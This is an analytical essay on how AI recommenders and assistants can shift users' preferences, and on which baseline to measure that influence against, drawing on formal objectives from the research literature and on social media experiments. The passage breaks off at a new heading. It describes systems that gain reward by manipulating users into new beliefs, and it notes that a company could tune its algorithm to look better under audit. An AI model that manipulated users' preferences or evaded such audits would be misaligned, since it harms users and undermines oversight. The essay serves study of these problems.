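In the case where a system can turn Bob into a conspiracy theorist, each version of Bob scores the two actions as follows.

| | System does nothing | System shows conspiracies |
|---|---|---|
| Bob as he is now | +10 | −100 |
| Bob once converted | −100 | +100 |

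Showing Bob conspiracies converts him by the next step, and doing nothing returns him to his present state. Suppose the system maximises what Carroll and colleagues call real-time reward, in which the person scores each step by the preferences they have at that step. A recommender that learns from clicks does roughly this. Over H steps, doing nothing earns 10H. Showing conspiracies throughout earns −100 on the first step and +100 on each of the others, or 100H − 200 in total. Doing nothing therefore earns more over two steps (20 against 0), but converting Bob earns more over three (100 against 30), and the gap grows with each further step.

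They also prove a more general result for a person with two possible selves and a change that can't be undone. If the best long-run average reward after the change is higher than any available without it, a system that plans far enough ahead will always have an incentive to cause the change.

A defender of real-time reward could say that the example uses a badly chosen number. If conversion would be a disaster for Bob, he should score it so far below −100 that no amount of later enthusiasm makes up for it. Carroll and colleagues answer that the converted Bob could then raise his own score in response, and the two would go on countering each other's scores forever. Real-time reward adds one self's points to another's, which makes sense only if a point is worth the same to both, and the scores can't establish that.

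### Two ways of building inaction into the objective

A designer might instead let the inaction baseline decide whose scores count. Carroll and colleagues' natural-shifts objective is

max_π E[ Σ_t Σ_θ P(θ_t = θ | π_noop) · R_θ(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1}) ].

Under this baseline, the system can take any actions, and each step is scored by the preferences the person would have had at that time without the system. They place both of the 2022 methods, the penalty based on random feeds and the path-specific objective, under this heading. The baseline protects Bob because he would never have converted without the system. Over three steps, doing nothing therefore scores 30 and showing conspiracies scores −300.

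This baseline doesn't protect Derek, a character adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit. Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if poetry won't make him happy. Left alone, he never starts writing but keeps wanting to be a poet. An AI assistant could motivate him to start, but once he lives as a poet he will hate it and score each further step of that life at −10. The sum includes only the scores of the Derek who would exist without the system, and that Derek values a life of poetry highly. The system therefore does best by making him a poet and keeping him one, although this moves him away from his natural path and makes him miserable.

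The objective fails here because it uses the baseline only to choose the preferences by which outcomes are judged. Even without the system's influence, a person may want something that will change him, and the system then earns its reward by changing him. Whether that is wrong in Derek's case is less clear than Carroll and colleagues suggest, since some people would knowingly choose an unhappy life of poetry. But if the aim was to keep the system from influencing him, the objective does not achieve it.

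The other option is to forbid influence outright and then let the current self do the scoring:

max_π E[ Σ_t R_{θ_t}(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1}) ], subject to P(ξ^θ | π) = P(ξ^θ | π_noop).

This constrained objective leaves Bob and Derek alone, but it also leaves nearly everyone else alone, because doing nothing is the only optimal policy in most of the paper's examples. The system can't help people improve on the path they were already taking, even if they want it to. Carroll and colleagues think that a change in someone's beliefs generally shouldn't count as a change in their reward function, but they doubt that current methods of learning preferences can separate the two. If θ includes beliefs, an assistant also breaks the constraint when it corrects a patient's mistake about her medicine.

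### Requiring every possible self to agree

Their own proposal gives inaction a different job. A policy is "unambiguously desirable" if every self the person could become would score it at least as highly as having the system do nothing:

EU_θ(π) ≥ EU_θ(π_noop) for every θ in Θ,

where EU_θ(π) is the total score that self θ expects under policy π. Preferences may now move as far as they like from their natural path. The comparison is between having the system and not having it, and each possible self has a veto. Carroll and colleagues describe this as a generalisation of Pettigrew's rule for nudges, on which people should agree both before and after a nudge that it did them good.

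Over three steps, the converted Bob scores a stream of conspiracies at 300 and inaction at −300, so he approves of the stream. The present Bob scores the stream at −300 and inaction at 30, so he vetoes it, and his veto is enough to rule it out. Any policy that shows him conspiracies even once fails in the same way.

Doing nothing always passes this test, because it is as good as itself. To keep the system from settling for inaction needlessly, Carroll and colleagues also require Pareto efficiency, meaning that the system should not choose a policy if another one that passes is better for some self and worse for none. They call the combination ParetoUD. It can rule inaction out, as in the case of Taylor, who is stuck between becoming a cook and a teacher. Taylor the cook would rather be a cook, Taylor the teacher would rather teach, and the undecided Taylor would be happy with either. All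 three agree that staying stuck is the worst outcome, so the assistant should push Taylor towards either career.

Kanwal and Tran criticised this proposal in 2026. They argue that inaction always satisfies the combined criterion, because it leaves a person's reward function unchanged. The case of Taylor is a counterexample, since inaction passes the first half of the criterion and fails the second. Inaction also does not leave people unchanged in this model, because they may change a good deal on their own. Kanwal and Tran are right, however, that the criterion would often recommend doing nothing, which Carroll and colleagues name as its main weakness.

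The number of vetoes explains much of this. A possible self gets a veto if any available policy could produce it, even if the policy under consideration would not. Suppose Taylor's assistant were also persuasive enough to produce a Taylor devoted to the present routine, who would score both careers below staying put. Even if nobody plans to use that ability, this fourth Taylor is now reachable, so both careers fail the test and only inaction is permissible. A more persuasive assistant therefore has fewer permissible ways to help. This restriction may be a sensible precaution with an untrusted system, but it is an odd reason to leave Taylor stuck.

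ParetoUD sometimes permits too much. In one of the paper's appendices, Charlie drinks one unit of water a day and wants to drink two, but he always drinks one unit less than he aims for. His assistant can frighten him about dehydration until he aims for three and so drinks two. Carroll and colleagues list this as the optimal policy under ParetoUD and mark it as hard to assess. The calm Charlie gets the two units he wanted. The frightened Charlie rates his situation at −5, but presumably he would feel worse if he drank only one. Neither counts the fear against the assistant, because each compares amounts of water with his own level of worry held fixed. Carroll and colleagues note as a limitation that their model cannot directly represent preferences about how one's preferences change, and Charlie's case is a good argument for adding them.

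### The same numbers with a different story

Diana is tired and scrolling through her phone on the couch. An AI personal trainer can leave her alone or nudge her to work out, which would give her energy. When tired, Diana scores being left alone at +10 and a nudge at −100. When energised, she scores a nudge at +100 and being left alone at −100, even for times when she will be tired and won't want a nudge. If the trainer does nothing, she goes back to being tired. The numbers and transitions are all the same as in Bob's case.

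Many people will think that the trainer should nudge Diana and that the other system should leave Bob alone. If they are right, no rule that uses only the states, scores and transitions can get both cases right. Real-time reward gets Diana off the couch, but it also makes Bob a conspiracy theorist. The natural-shifts objective, the constrained objective and ParetoUD all leave Bob alone, but they also leave Diana on the couch. Carroll and colleagues imagine a single system that starts at random in one situation or the other. Any such rule will recommend the same behaviour in both, so it will be wrong in one of them.

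One reply is that a better model would include the facts that separate the two stories, since conspiracy theories are mostly false and exercise is mostly good for people. Carroll and colleagues don't deny this, but they doubt that anyone could build such a model. The scores come from asking people or watching what they do, and a harmful change may well produce the same scores as a helpful one. Designers can write special rules for two toy examples, but not for a general assistant that might affect someone's hobbies, holidays and choice of political party, often in situations that nobody foresaw. The argument requires only one pair of cases with the same numbers and different right answers, so it doesn't depend on being right about Diana. Carroll and colleagues allow that she may have every right to be left alone, in which case the trainer is being paternalistic.

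The inaction baseline can still measure influence, but the example weakens the idea that departing from it is suspect in itself. The paper labels Bob's state without the system "natural" and Diana's "tired", although both are natural by the definition. Readers told that a system has moved Bob away from his natural state will probably object before learning anything else about him, but the system has also moved Diana away from hers.

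### One product, every product, or everyone's

Before the trainer does anything, Diana is already scrolling, presumably through a feed that another company's recommender has arranged. The feed would still be there without the trainer, so her natural reward evolution includes the influence of a different AI system. Under the definition, the feed's hold on her counts as natural, while the trainer's attempt to get her away from it counts as influence.

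Even for a single product, its absence has to be defined. Krakovna and colleagues mention a definition by Stuart Armstrong and Benjamin Levinstein in which the system is never turned on, but they themselves use one in which the system is running and always does nothing. The two can affect a person quite differently. A woman whose assistant has stopped answering may wait for it instead of asking a friend for advice, as she would if she had no assistant.

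For a feed, Carroll and colleagues had to choose an action to represent doing nothing. In one example, clickbait disillusions readers. They chose ordinary news as the baseline there, because a site that ranks items by votes would serve it by default. They call the choice "somewhat arbitrary". If a site already served clickbait by default, the same reasoning would make disillusionment the reader's natural state, and a switch to ordinary news would count as influence.

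How much is removed can matter more than any of this. Suppose the user whose interest in politics ends the year at 60 under assistant A would have ended up as follows.

| What is absent | Her interest after a year | Shift under A |
|---|---|---|
| A only, so she switches to a rival | 58 | +2 |
| All such assistants, for her alone | 45 | +15 |
| All such assistants, for everyone | 38 | +22 |

Each row describes the absence of the system, and someone could reasonably ask about any of them. If she is choosing between A and its rival, the relevant figure is +2. If she is thinking of giving up such assistants altogether, it is +15. For a legislature considering a ban, it is +22, because her friends would stop using them too and would presumably talk less about politics at dinner.

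The first row deserves the most attention because it favors the companies. If A and its rival are much alike, each company can truthfully report that its users would have ended up with nearly the same preferences without its product. The two reports of +2 add up to 4, although the products together are responsible for a shift of about 15. Both reports are accurate, because each measures the effect of one product while the other was available to replace it. A regulator who allowed each product a shift of 5 points would pass both of them and ten more like them.

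The last row is the hardest to fill in. Kanwal and Tran point out that people's preferences develop together, through shared surroundings and one another's reactions, so effects on a group don't reduce to effects on its individual members. An auditor who takes the assistant away from one woman will find 45, because her friends still have theirs. To find 38, the auditor would have to take it away from everyone the woman knows. To learn what a country would be like without such products, the auditor would have to guess what would have developed in their place. Wider removals come closer to the question the public is asking, but the answers are more speculative.

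### Ten small releases

Companies rarely compare a product with its absence. They compare a new release with the one before it, which is cheap and which tells them whether to ship. Suppose a company does this carefully, and has a rule that no release may shift users' interest in politics by more than 5 points. It ships ten releases. Users of each one end up 3 points higher than they would have on its predecessor, so every release passes. If p_k is the average user's interest under release k, then

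p_10 − p_0 = (p_1 − p_0) + (p_2 − p_1) + … + (p_10 − p_9) = 10 × 3 = 30.

Users who would have been at 50 are at 80, and no test has ever reported a problem. Had the company compared each release with the original instead, the second would have failed, at 6 points. (The sum assumes that the effects last and simply add up. If they fade, the total is smaller, and if each release makes users more receptive to the next, it is larger.)

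The fisheries scientist Daniel Pauly described a similar pattern in 1995 and named it the "shifting baseline syndrome". In his account, each generation of fisheries scientists took the stocks at the start of its own career as the baseline, so a long decline looked modest to each of them. The company's problem should be easier, because it has all ten test results and only has to add them together, whereas Pauly's scientists had little usable data from before their time and he wanted them to use old anecdotes about past catches.

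Comparing each release with its predecessor resembles the stepwise inaction baseline, which also resets after each action. But a stepwise penalty would still have applied to the company's small shifts. If the penalty per point is constant, ten shifts of 3 points incur the same total penalty as one shift of 30, so splitting a large change into small ones doesn't reduce it. The company's rule fails because it ignores any shift below a threshold. The company could keep its moving baseline and limit the running total instead.

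A running total also has a drawback, because it could mean either the net change or the sum of the penalties for each step. If one release raises interest by 3 points and the next lowers it by 3, the net change is zero but the stepwise penalties add up to 6. Penalizing both changes makes sense if the worry is that the company keeps shifting people's interest, but less sense if the second release was meant to correct the first.

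Comparing everything with the original release avoids this choice but is harder to carry out. The company would have to keep some users on the original for years. Their friends would be using newer releases, so even those users would not change in the way they would have if the company had never updated anything.

### An influence budget

Kanwal and Tran propose a limit of this cumulative kind. They want a system to improve a person's well-being as far as it can, subject to several constraints, one of which they call bounded influence. It compares the system's policy π with a reference policy π_0. The divergence at time t is the distance between the preferences the person would be expected to have under each:

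Δ(t) = d( E_π[θ_t], E_{π_0}[θ_t] ).

The system must then meet two conditions:

Σ_t Δ(t) ≤ B, and Δ(t) ≤ δ_max for all t.

B is the influence budget for the whole period, and δ_max is meant to limit how fast preferences shift.

With the original release as π_0, this formula would detect the company's drift. The divergence is 3 after the first release, 6 after the second and 30 after the tenth, so a δ_max of 5 stops the process at the second release. The cumulative sum over all ten is 3 + 6 + … + 30 = 165. But if the company resets π_0 to the latest release each time, the divergence is always 3 and the drift is still allowed, as before. To solve the moving-baseline problem, the formula must be combined with a rule against replacing the reference.

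The budget adds up the distance at every moment, so a shift uses more of it the longer it lasts. This is why a change of 30 points produced a sum of 165. Measured daily, a one-point shift that lasts a thousand days uses 1,000 units, while a thirty-point shift that wears off after a day uses 30. One reason to measure change this way is that lasting changes usually matter more. But a fixed budget would allow a good teacher only a tiny influence, because that influence lasts for decades.

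The limit δ_max doesn't quite work as Kanwal and Tran intend either. They introduce it as a bound on the speed of change, but Δ(t) is the distance from the reference, so the condition caps how far a person may be from the reference at any time. With a cap of 5, a system could move someone from 5 points above the reference to 5 points below it in a single step, while a drift of a tenth of a point a month would eventually break the rule. To limit speed, they would have to cap how much the gap changes from one step to the next.

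Comparing averages can also miss influence. Suppose a feed has an even chance of pushing a user 20 points to the left or 20 points to the right. Her expected position is the same as it would have been without the feed, so Δ(t) is zero and the feed has used none of its budget. Carroll and colleagues' definition would count this as influence because it compares whole distributions, but it would also count almost anything else, and it doesn't measure the size of the influence. An auditor who wants to both detect such effects and measure their size could use the distance between the distributions of the user's position with and without the feed, instead of the distance between their averages.

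Someone must choose π_0 before any of this can start, and Kanwal and Tran leave that choice open. They say that the right reference depends on cultural and developmental context, and they list the choice among the modelling decisions that carry normative commitments. In some settings the reference might be minimal intervention, although they concede that this is a poor guide when a person is already on a harmful path. They suggest that in education it might be a human tutor.

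Using a human tutor as the reference instead of minimal intervention can reverse which AI tutors pass. Suppose a girl's interest in mathematics starts at 50 and would fall to 45 without help, but would rise to 65 with a human tutor. One AI tutor raises it to 68 and another leaves it at 50. An AI tutor passes if its result is within 10 points of the reference. With minimal intervention as the reference, the first AI tutor is 23 points away and fails, while the second is 5 points away and passes. With the human tutor as the reference, the first is 3 points away and passes, while the second is 15 points away and fails. The human tutor seems plainly the better reference here, since a tutor who doesn't increase a child's interest isn't doing the job.

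There is also a reason to use a human tutor as the baseline that doesn't depend on liking the result. Parents and schools already accept that a teacher may get a child to care about a subject, so it is fair to hold a machine to the same standard. However, this reason concerns what influence is acceptable and no longer has much to do with the system's absence. Tutors vary, and someone has to decide whether the standard is an average tutor, an inspiring one or the one this family would have hired. Many families would have hired nobody, and for their children a human tutor is a moralised baseline, because it describes the teaching they ought to have had.

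## What experiments on social media feeds and chatbots compare against

In a field experiment, the baseline is whatever the comparison group does. Some comparison groups scroll the platform's usual feed, some scroll a feed sorted by time, and some stay off the platform. Researchers have run large experiments of each kind, mostly about politics, and the results look contradictory. On X (formerly Twitter), switching on a feed algorithm changed people's opinions. On Facebook, taking people off the algorithm, or even off the platform, changed their political attitudes very little. The results may differ partly because the experiments used different baselines.

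### Chronological feeds on Facebook and Instagram

During the 2020 US presidential election, academics working with Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, gave some consenting users a chronological feed, with the newest posts at the top. The comparison group kept the company's default ranked feed. The experiment ran for three months, from 24 September to 23 December, and Andrew Guess and colleagues reported it in 2023 in *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?*

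*First Findings Shed Light on Role of Social Media Algorithms*, the research team's announcement from the University of Texas at Austin, lists large changes in what people saw. On Facebook, the chronological feed contained 15.2% more political content and 68.8% more content from untrustworthy sources, but 43% less uncivil content. Participants with the default feed spent 73% more time on Facebook each day than the average US user. Those with the chronological feed spent 37% more, which is about a fifth less time than the default group.

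Guess and colleagues found no significant effect on political knowledge, polarization over issues, or affective polarization, which is the gap between how warmly people feel towards their own party and towards the other one. Cunningham (2023), in a critique of the experiments, puts the margin of error for affective polarization at about plus or minus 0.03 standard deviations (a measure of how widely people's answers spread), so an effect much larger than that is unlikely.

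But this is the effect of changing one person's feed for a short time. Cunningham notes that participants answered the survey after about six weeks on average, and that their friends and family kept their usual feeds. Iyer (2023), in *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies*, adds that people with a chronological feed still saw posts from friends whose own feeds were ranked. Cunningham's rough guess is that the total effect of social media could be ten or twenty times what such experiments detect. Twenty times 0.03 is 0.6 standard deviations, more than half of the 1.1 by which affective polarization grew in the United States over forty years. Cunningham still doubts that social media caused most of that growth, because polarization had been rising for twenty years before social media existed, and between 1996 and 2012 it rose fastest among the groups least likely to be online.

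The result could also reflect effects that cancelled out. Less incivility might make people warmer towards the other party, while more political and untrustworthy content might make them colder. An experiment that changes only one thing is easier to interpret. Nyhan, Settle and colleagues (2023), in *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, cut posts from politically like-minded sources by about a third for 23,377 Facebook users. They found no measurable effect on eight attitudes.

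On X, by contrast, changing the ranking of one kind of post did have an effect. In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) built a tool that re-ranks a feed as the user loads it, moving posts that express antidemocratic attitudes or partisan animosity up or down. The news site The Decoder reports that they tried it on 1,256 US users during the 2024 campaign, and that the ranking affected hostility towards the other side. Because they started from X's own ranked feed, their result concerns only that kind of post and doesn't show how X's algorithm as a whole affects people relative to a chronological feed.

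### A default feed that changed during the experiment

The comparison group in the experiment by Guess and colleagues used Meta's default ranking, which Meta changed partway through. Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) point out in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* that the company made 63 emergency "break-glass" changes to Facebook's feed after the election. Meta designed them to make news from untrustworthy sources less visible while claims of voter fraud were spreading. Guess and colleagues had not reported these changes, although they acknowledged that a different ranking system might have given different results.

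Bagchi and colleagues used a separate dataset from Meta to estimate that the untrustworthy share of news views fell by around 24%. Guess and colleagues had found that untrustworthy content was 40.9% less common in the ranked feed than in the chronological one. (This is the 68.8% increase above, expressed relative to the chronological feed instead of the ranked one.) A considerable part of the gap between the feeds may therefore come from the emergency changes.

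Untrustworthy content made up 2.6% of Facebook feeds on average, and the chronological feed raised that share by 68.8%, to about 4.4%. If the emergency changes had lowered the default feed's share by 24% throughout the experiment, the share under Facebook's usual ranking would have been about 3.4%. As a rough estimate, the chronological feed would then have contained only 28% more untrustworthy content than the usual feed.

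The true correction could be smaller, because the drop that Bagchi and colleagues measured began on 3 November, almost six weeks into the experiment, so the emergency changes could have lowered the default figure for only part of the period. But false stories about the election may have surged at the same time and hidden part of the drop, which would make the correction larger. The two teams also defined untrustworthy content differently.

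This criticism most weakens the claim that Facebook's ordinary algorithm shields people from misinformation better than a chronological feed does. It probably matters less for the result on attitudes, because the average participant answered the attitude questions at about the time the drop began. But the feed was not typical even before the drop, because, as Cunningham notes, Facebook had already sharply reduced the amount of partisan content in circulation.

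An experimenter who compares a new feed with "the status quo" therefore needs a record of what the status quo was, which outsiders rarely have. The public still doesn't know when Meta made most of the 63 changes or what each one did. Bagchi and colleagues warn that a company could even adjust its algorithm to look better while researchers are studying it.

### Paying people to leave

Other experiments compare using a platform with not using it. Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues (2024), in *The effects of Facebook and Instagram on the 2020 election*, recruited 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users who spent more than 15 minutes a day on the platform. They paid a random 27% of these users $150 to deactivate their accounts for the six weeks before election day.

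The comparison group received $25 to deactivate for only the first week. The researchers hoped that giving everyone some time off would keep dropout rates similar in both groups and keep participants from guessing what they were supposed to say. The experiment therefore measures the effect of five more weeks away, relative to people who had recently come back from a break.

The effects on affective polarization, issue polarization, turnout and opinions of the candidates were close to zero. Political participation fell, mainly because people participated less online. Leaving Facebook may also have reduced self-reported votes for Donald Trump relative to his opponent, but this effect did not meet the threshold the researchers had set in advance.

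This is a no-platform baseline only in a limited sense, because participants gave up one platform but could still use WhatsApp and Messenger or spend the time on a rival. Their position is closer to that of the woman who switches from assistant A to a similar product, where the shift was 2 points, than to that of someone who gives up all such products. Allcott and colleagues also warn that removing a platform for everyone could change how people get information and what the news media cover.

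The participants were also unusual. Meta invited 10.6 million Facebook users, and fewer than one in 500 ended up in the analysis. The analysis excludes anyone who would not leave Facebook for $150, and Facebook may affect those people more than it affects people who would leave.

An earlier deactivation experiment seems to contradict this one. In 2018 Hunt Allcott and other colleagues paid people to leave Facebook for a month, and their index of political polarization fell by 0.16 standard deviations. Cunningham looked at the index's components and found that by far the largest contribution came from questions about how often people had seen news that helped them understand each party's point of view. Without those questions, the effect is half as large and no longer statistically significant.

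As expected, people who leave Facebook see different news, but most researchers would not call that a change in polarization. The 2018 experiment found no significant effect on the two measures of affective polarization either. Both experiments compared Facebook with roughly the same alternative, so their disagreement has more to do with their definitions of polarization than with the baseline.

### What a chronological feed favours

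Sorting a feed by time is also a rule for ranking posts, though it seems neutral because nobody decides which posts deserve attention. It favours accounts that post often and accounts that posted just before the user opened the app. Suppose a woman follows ten friends who each post once a day and a newspaper that posts forty times. The newspaper takes up 80% of her feed, even if she cares more about her friends. If it doubles its output, its share rises to 89%.

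The sorting rule can have a large effect on what people see. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues found in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (2026) that posts from news organisations made up 27% of chronological feeds on X and 11% of algorithmic ones. A designer who thought people should see more of their friends and less news could reasonably call the chronological feed the biased one.

A chronological feed also depends on whom the user follows, and some researchers choose it for that reason. In *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, Milli and colleagues audited Twitter's engagement-based timeline, which favours posts that users are likely to react to. They showed users posts from that timeline and from a chronological one, and asked how each post made them feel about their own political side and the other side. The posts the engagement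 algorithm selected tended to make users feel better about their own side and worse about the other. Milli and colleagues conclude that the algorithm selects more polarizing content than users' choices of whom to follow would produce alone.

They also compared the engagement timeline with users' stated preferences, meaning what people say they want to see. Researchers can give a group of people a chronological feed for a year and observe how their preferences develop, but a statement of what someone wants to see today doesn't show any development over time. Researchers can use it to tell that a feed serves her badly, but not how far the feed has changed her. The two comparisons can also conflict, as when a user asks for less politics and the platform obliges, so that her feed departs from the chronological one because it respects her stated preferences.

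The audit recorded reactions to single posts, and Milli and colleagues say it is unclear whether ranking has lasting effects on attitudes. They add that ranking can influence people indirectly by rewarding some kinds of post, which changes what users write. So on a platform where most people use a ranked feed, a chronological or random feed will still show many posts written with the ranking in mind.

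### Switching X's algorithm on and off

A list of followed accounts is a good record of someone's own choices only if she made them without the algorithm's help. The experiment by Gauthier and colleagues suggests that people often choose accounts with its help. In the summer of 2023, X let users choose between a chronological feed and an algorithmic one, so the researchers could run the experiment without the company's cooperation. They recruited active users in the United States, and 4,965 completed the study. At the start, 76% were using the algorithmic feed, which was the default, and the rest were using the chronological feed.

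The researchers randomly assigned each person to either the chronological or the algorithmic feed for about seven weeks. They compared people who switched feeds with people who started on the same feed and kept it, so they could measure the effect of turning the algorithm on separately from the effect of turning it off.

Switching the algorithm on moved an index of opinions about policies and current events 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction (95% confidence interval 0.04 to 0.21). Switching it off moved the index by 0.02, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. The second estimate is precise enough to rule out a reversal as large as the 0.12 shift.

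| Feed at the start | Feed during the experiment | Investigations of Trump unacceptable | Anti-Zelensky sentiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chronological | Chronological | 19.6% | 33.4% |
| Chronological | Algorithmic | 25.2% | 40.9% |
| Algorithmic | Algorithmic | 23.4% | 41.0% |
| Algorithmic | Chronological | 22.4% | 40.2% |

People in the first and last rows all used a chronological feed, yet 33.4% of one group and 40.2% of the other expressed negative views of Volodymyr Zelensky, Ukraine's president. People had chosen their own starting feeds, so this gap is not an experimental result, unlike the comparisons within each pair.

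Gauthier and colleagues attribute the asymmetry to whom people followed. Those who switched the algorithm on became more likely to follow conservative activists, and people keep following such accounts after the algorithm is off, which changes their chronological feed. Among participants who began on a chronological feed, those who switched the algorithm on for seven weeks ended up with chronological feeds containing 60% more posts from conservative accounts than the feeds of those who never switched. This figure is less certain than the survey results because it comes from a small subset of participants who recorded their feeds with a browser extension.

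The asymmetry makes it harder to call either feed the baseline. Write Y(c→a) for the opinion of someone who begins on a chronological feed and moves to an algorithmic one, and label the other combinations in the same way. The effects of adding and removing the algorithm are then

adding: Y(c→a) − Y(c→c)

removing: Y(a→c) − Y(a→a).

If only the current feed mattered, switching from one feed to another would have an effect equal in size and opposite in sign to switching the other way. On X it does not, so the effect of a feed seems to depend on what came before it.

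Under assistant A, the woman's interest in politics ended the year at 60, whereas a chronological feed would have left it at 55. If A led her to follow new accounts, switching her to a chronological feed now might leave her interest at 60. An experiment that removes A would then measure an effect of zero, even though A had raised her interest by 5 points.

The right comparison depends on the question. To find out what the algorithm has done to a user, an auditor needs c→c, a chronological feed of accounts she chose to follow without the algorithm. To tell her what would happen if she turned the algorithm off today, the auditor needs a→c, and the sensible baseline is her current algorithmic feed. The auditor could try to approximate c→c by showing only accounts she followed before the algorithm arrived, but that would also exclude accounts she would have found on her own.

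This may explain the result on Facebook and Instagram. Guess and colleagues took the algorithm away from people who had been using it, and on X that change had no detectable effect on opinions either. Their experiment can't rule out that the algorithm affected opinions when people first encountered it.

People who had chosen X's chronological feed were slightly older, better educated and more interested in hard news than the rest. Gauthier and colleagues reweighted the two groups to match on such traits and still found the asymmetry, but they accept that an unmeasured trait, such as a desire for control, might explain part of it.

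Many of the chronological users had probably seen the algorithm before, too, since Twitter introduced it in 2016. If its effects always lasted, those users should already have shown them when the experiment began. The effects may fade over several years, or the 2023 algorithm may have pushed people in a different direction from earlier versions. The researchers also stress that their results are specific to X at that time, and most of the effect came from Republicans and independents.

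### Preferences, attitudes, engagement and mood

Few of these experiments measure preferences in the strict sense, as rankings of one thing above another. The clearest case is Gauthier and colleagues' experiment, which asked participants to rank policy areas by priority. Switching the algorithm on shifted the rankings in a conservative direction by 0.11 standard deviations. Vote choice is also a preference in this sense, and leaving Facebook may have affected votes for Trump.

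Opinions about the investigations of Trump are attitudes that depend partly on beliefs about the facts. Someone could come to think that prosecutors had acted unfairly without changing what she wants from politics. Feelings towards a party are also attitudes, and they may be harder to shift. Switching X's algorithm on or off had no significant effect on affective polarization or on which party people identified with.

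Facebook's chronological feed cut the time people spent on the platform by about a fifth but did not change their measured attitudes. An auditor who treated time spent as a sign of what people want would have reported a shift in preferences that did not appear in the surveys.

Allcott, Gentzkow and Wittenbrink (2025) report in *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State* that six weeks off Facebook improved an index of happiness, depression and anxiety by 0.060 standard deviations, and six weeks off Instagram by 0.041, both compared with a group that left for one week. *Facebook increases political knowledge, reduces well-being*, a deactivation experiment during the 2022 French presidential election, gives an average of 0.05 across several studies. These gains in mood are small, and they don't show that anyone's preferences changed, since a person can feel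 a little better without Facebook and still want the same things.

### What a chatbot's users would do instead

Experiments on chatbots have no equivalent of the chronological feed, because a chatbot must generate each reply, whereas a social network can show existing posts without ranking them. The researcher has to decide what the comparison group will do, and each choice isolates a different effect.

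In an experiment by Costello and colleagues, talking to an AI system weakened people's belief in conspiracy theories. The measured effect of such a conversation depends on what the comparison group does. If that group talks to the same system about an unrelated subject, the difference reflects what the system said about the conspiracy theory, since both groups talked to it. If the comparison group reads the same arguments on a page, the difference reflects the effect of presenting them in conversation. If it does nothing, the difference includes every effect of taking part. The experiment measured belief, so a researcher who wanted to know whether chatbots change what people want would have to ask about that directly, for instance by having participants rank their plans for the next few years.

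A short conversation also can't show what happens to someone who consults a chatbot every day for a year. Researchers could study this as the deactivation experiments did, by paying regular users to stop. Some would switch to a rival chatbot, some would search the web, and others would ask a friend. The measured effect would depend on what they did instead, so researchers would have to record this to know what baseline they were using.

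The trial might also miss effects that outlast the chatbot, just as removing the algorithm on X seems to have missed lasting effects there. Suppose a man has relied on a companion chatbot for so long that he has lost touch with his friends. Taking the chatbot away won't bring them back, and the trial might find that his preferences don't change. To learn what the chatbot did to him, researchers would need to give one to people who have never used one and compare them with similar people who go without. This is the c→c comparison again, and it gets harder to make as more people try chatbots.

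## Whether an unshaped state of preferences exists

Parents, schools and neighbours have shaped the preferences even of people who have never used a chatbot. If everyone also had preferences that these influences hadn't shaped, those would be an obvious baseline, and it would matter much less which feed or product an experimenter removed. Thinkers have looked for such preferences in a life before society, in tastes that stay fixed while behaviour changes, and in the choices people would make if they made no mistakes.

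### Rousseau's natural man

Jean-Jacques Rousseau gave the best-known description of such a state in his *Discourse on the Origin of Inequality* (1755). He imagined human beings living alone in the forest who wanted little besides food, a mate and sleep. Once they settled together, they invented conveniences, grew used to them, and soon suffered more from losing them than they had gained from having them. They also began to compare themselves with one another. Rousseau distinguished *amour de soi*, the concern for oneself that any animal has, from *amour-propre*, the wish to rank above others, which he thought only society could produce. On this account, most of what a modern person wants comes from society.

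Rousseau wrote in the preface to his Discourse on Inequality that the state of nature may never have existed, but that we need an accurate idea of it to judge our present condition. That is a reasonable use of a hypothetical baseline, but this one contains very little. Rousseau's natural man wants only food, a mate and sleep. He has no preferences about novels, careers or elections, so he provides no natural political position from which to measure how far a newspaper has moved its readers. The comparison may help someone judge civilisation as a whole, but it can't separate the effects of one newspaper from those of another.

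### Stable tastes beneath changing behaviour

The economists George Stigler and Gary Becker looked for fixed underlying preferences in people as they are now. In *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum* (1977), they proposed that tastes neither change capriciously nor differ importantly between people. They compared tastes to the Rocky Mountains, which will still be there next year and are the same for everyone.

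This seems plainly false of a man who hears good music and comes to want more of it. Stigler and Becker reply that he never wanted hours of music in the first place. He wants music appreciation, M, which he produces from his time t and his skill S:

M = M(t, S).

A man's skill at appreciating music grows as he listens. Suppose a beginner needs an hour of Mozart to gain one unit of appreciation, and an experienced listener needs half an hour. The man consumes more appreciation as he gains experience because each unit takes less time, while its value to him relative to everything else stays the same. By contrast, past heroin use reduces the user's capacity for euphoria, so each unit of euphoria takes more of the drug. If his demand for euphoria hardly falls as a result, he will take more and more heroin while feeling less and less euphoria.

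Stigler and Becker treat advertising in the same way. Let x be the amount of a product that someone buys, p its price, and g(A) the benefit she believes each unit brings after she has seen an amount A of advertising. She gets Z = g(A)·x units of what she really wants, at a price of p/g(A) each. If a bottle of perfume costs $60 and a campaign doubles the prestige she thinks it gives her, the price of the original amount of prestige falls from $60 to $30. On their account, her tastes haven't changed, whether or not her belief is correct.

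If these tastes were the baseline, every induced shift in preferences would be zero. The music lover, the addict and the woman who overpays for perfume would all have the preferences they started with. The changes that worry people would still occur, but an investigator would have to record them as changes in skill, price or belief, each of which would need its own baseline.

Stigler and Becker also don't claim to have observed the fixed layer. They accept that nobody can prove their thesis directly, and they defend it as the more productive assumption because it leads economists to look for changes in prices and incomes instead of blaming taste. That may be good advice for explaining behaviour, but it gives no reason to think that people were better off, or more themselves, before their behaviour changed. There is also some evidence against the claim that people share the same tastes. *De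 Gustibus Non Est Disputandum: An Experimental Investigation* (2014), a field experiment that randomly changed the opportunities open to its participants, found considerable differences between people in measures of risk-taking, competitiveness and confidence. A defender could attribute these to differences in skill or experience, but the thesis would then be harder to test.

### The person who makes no mistakes

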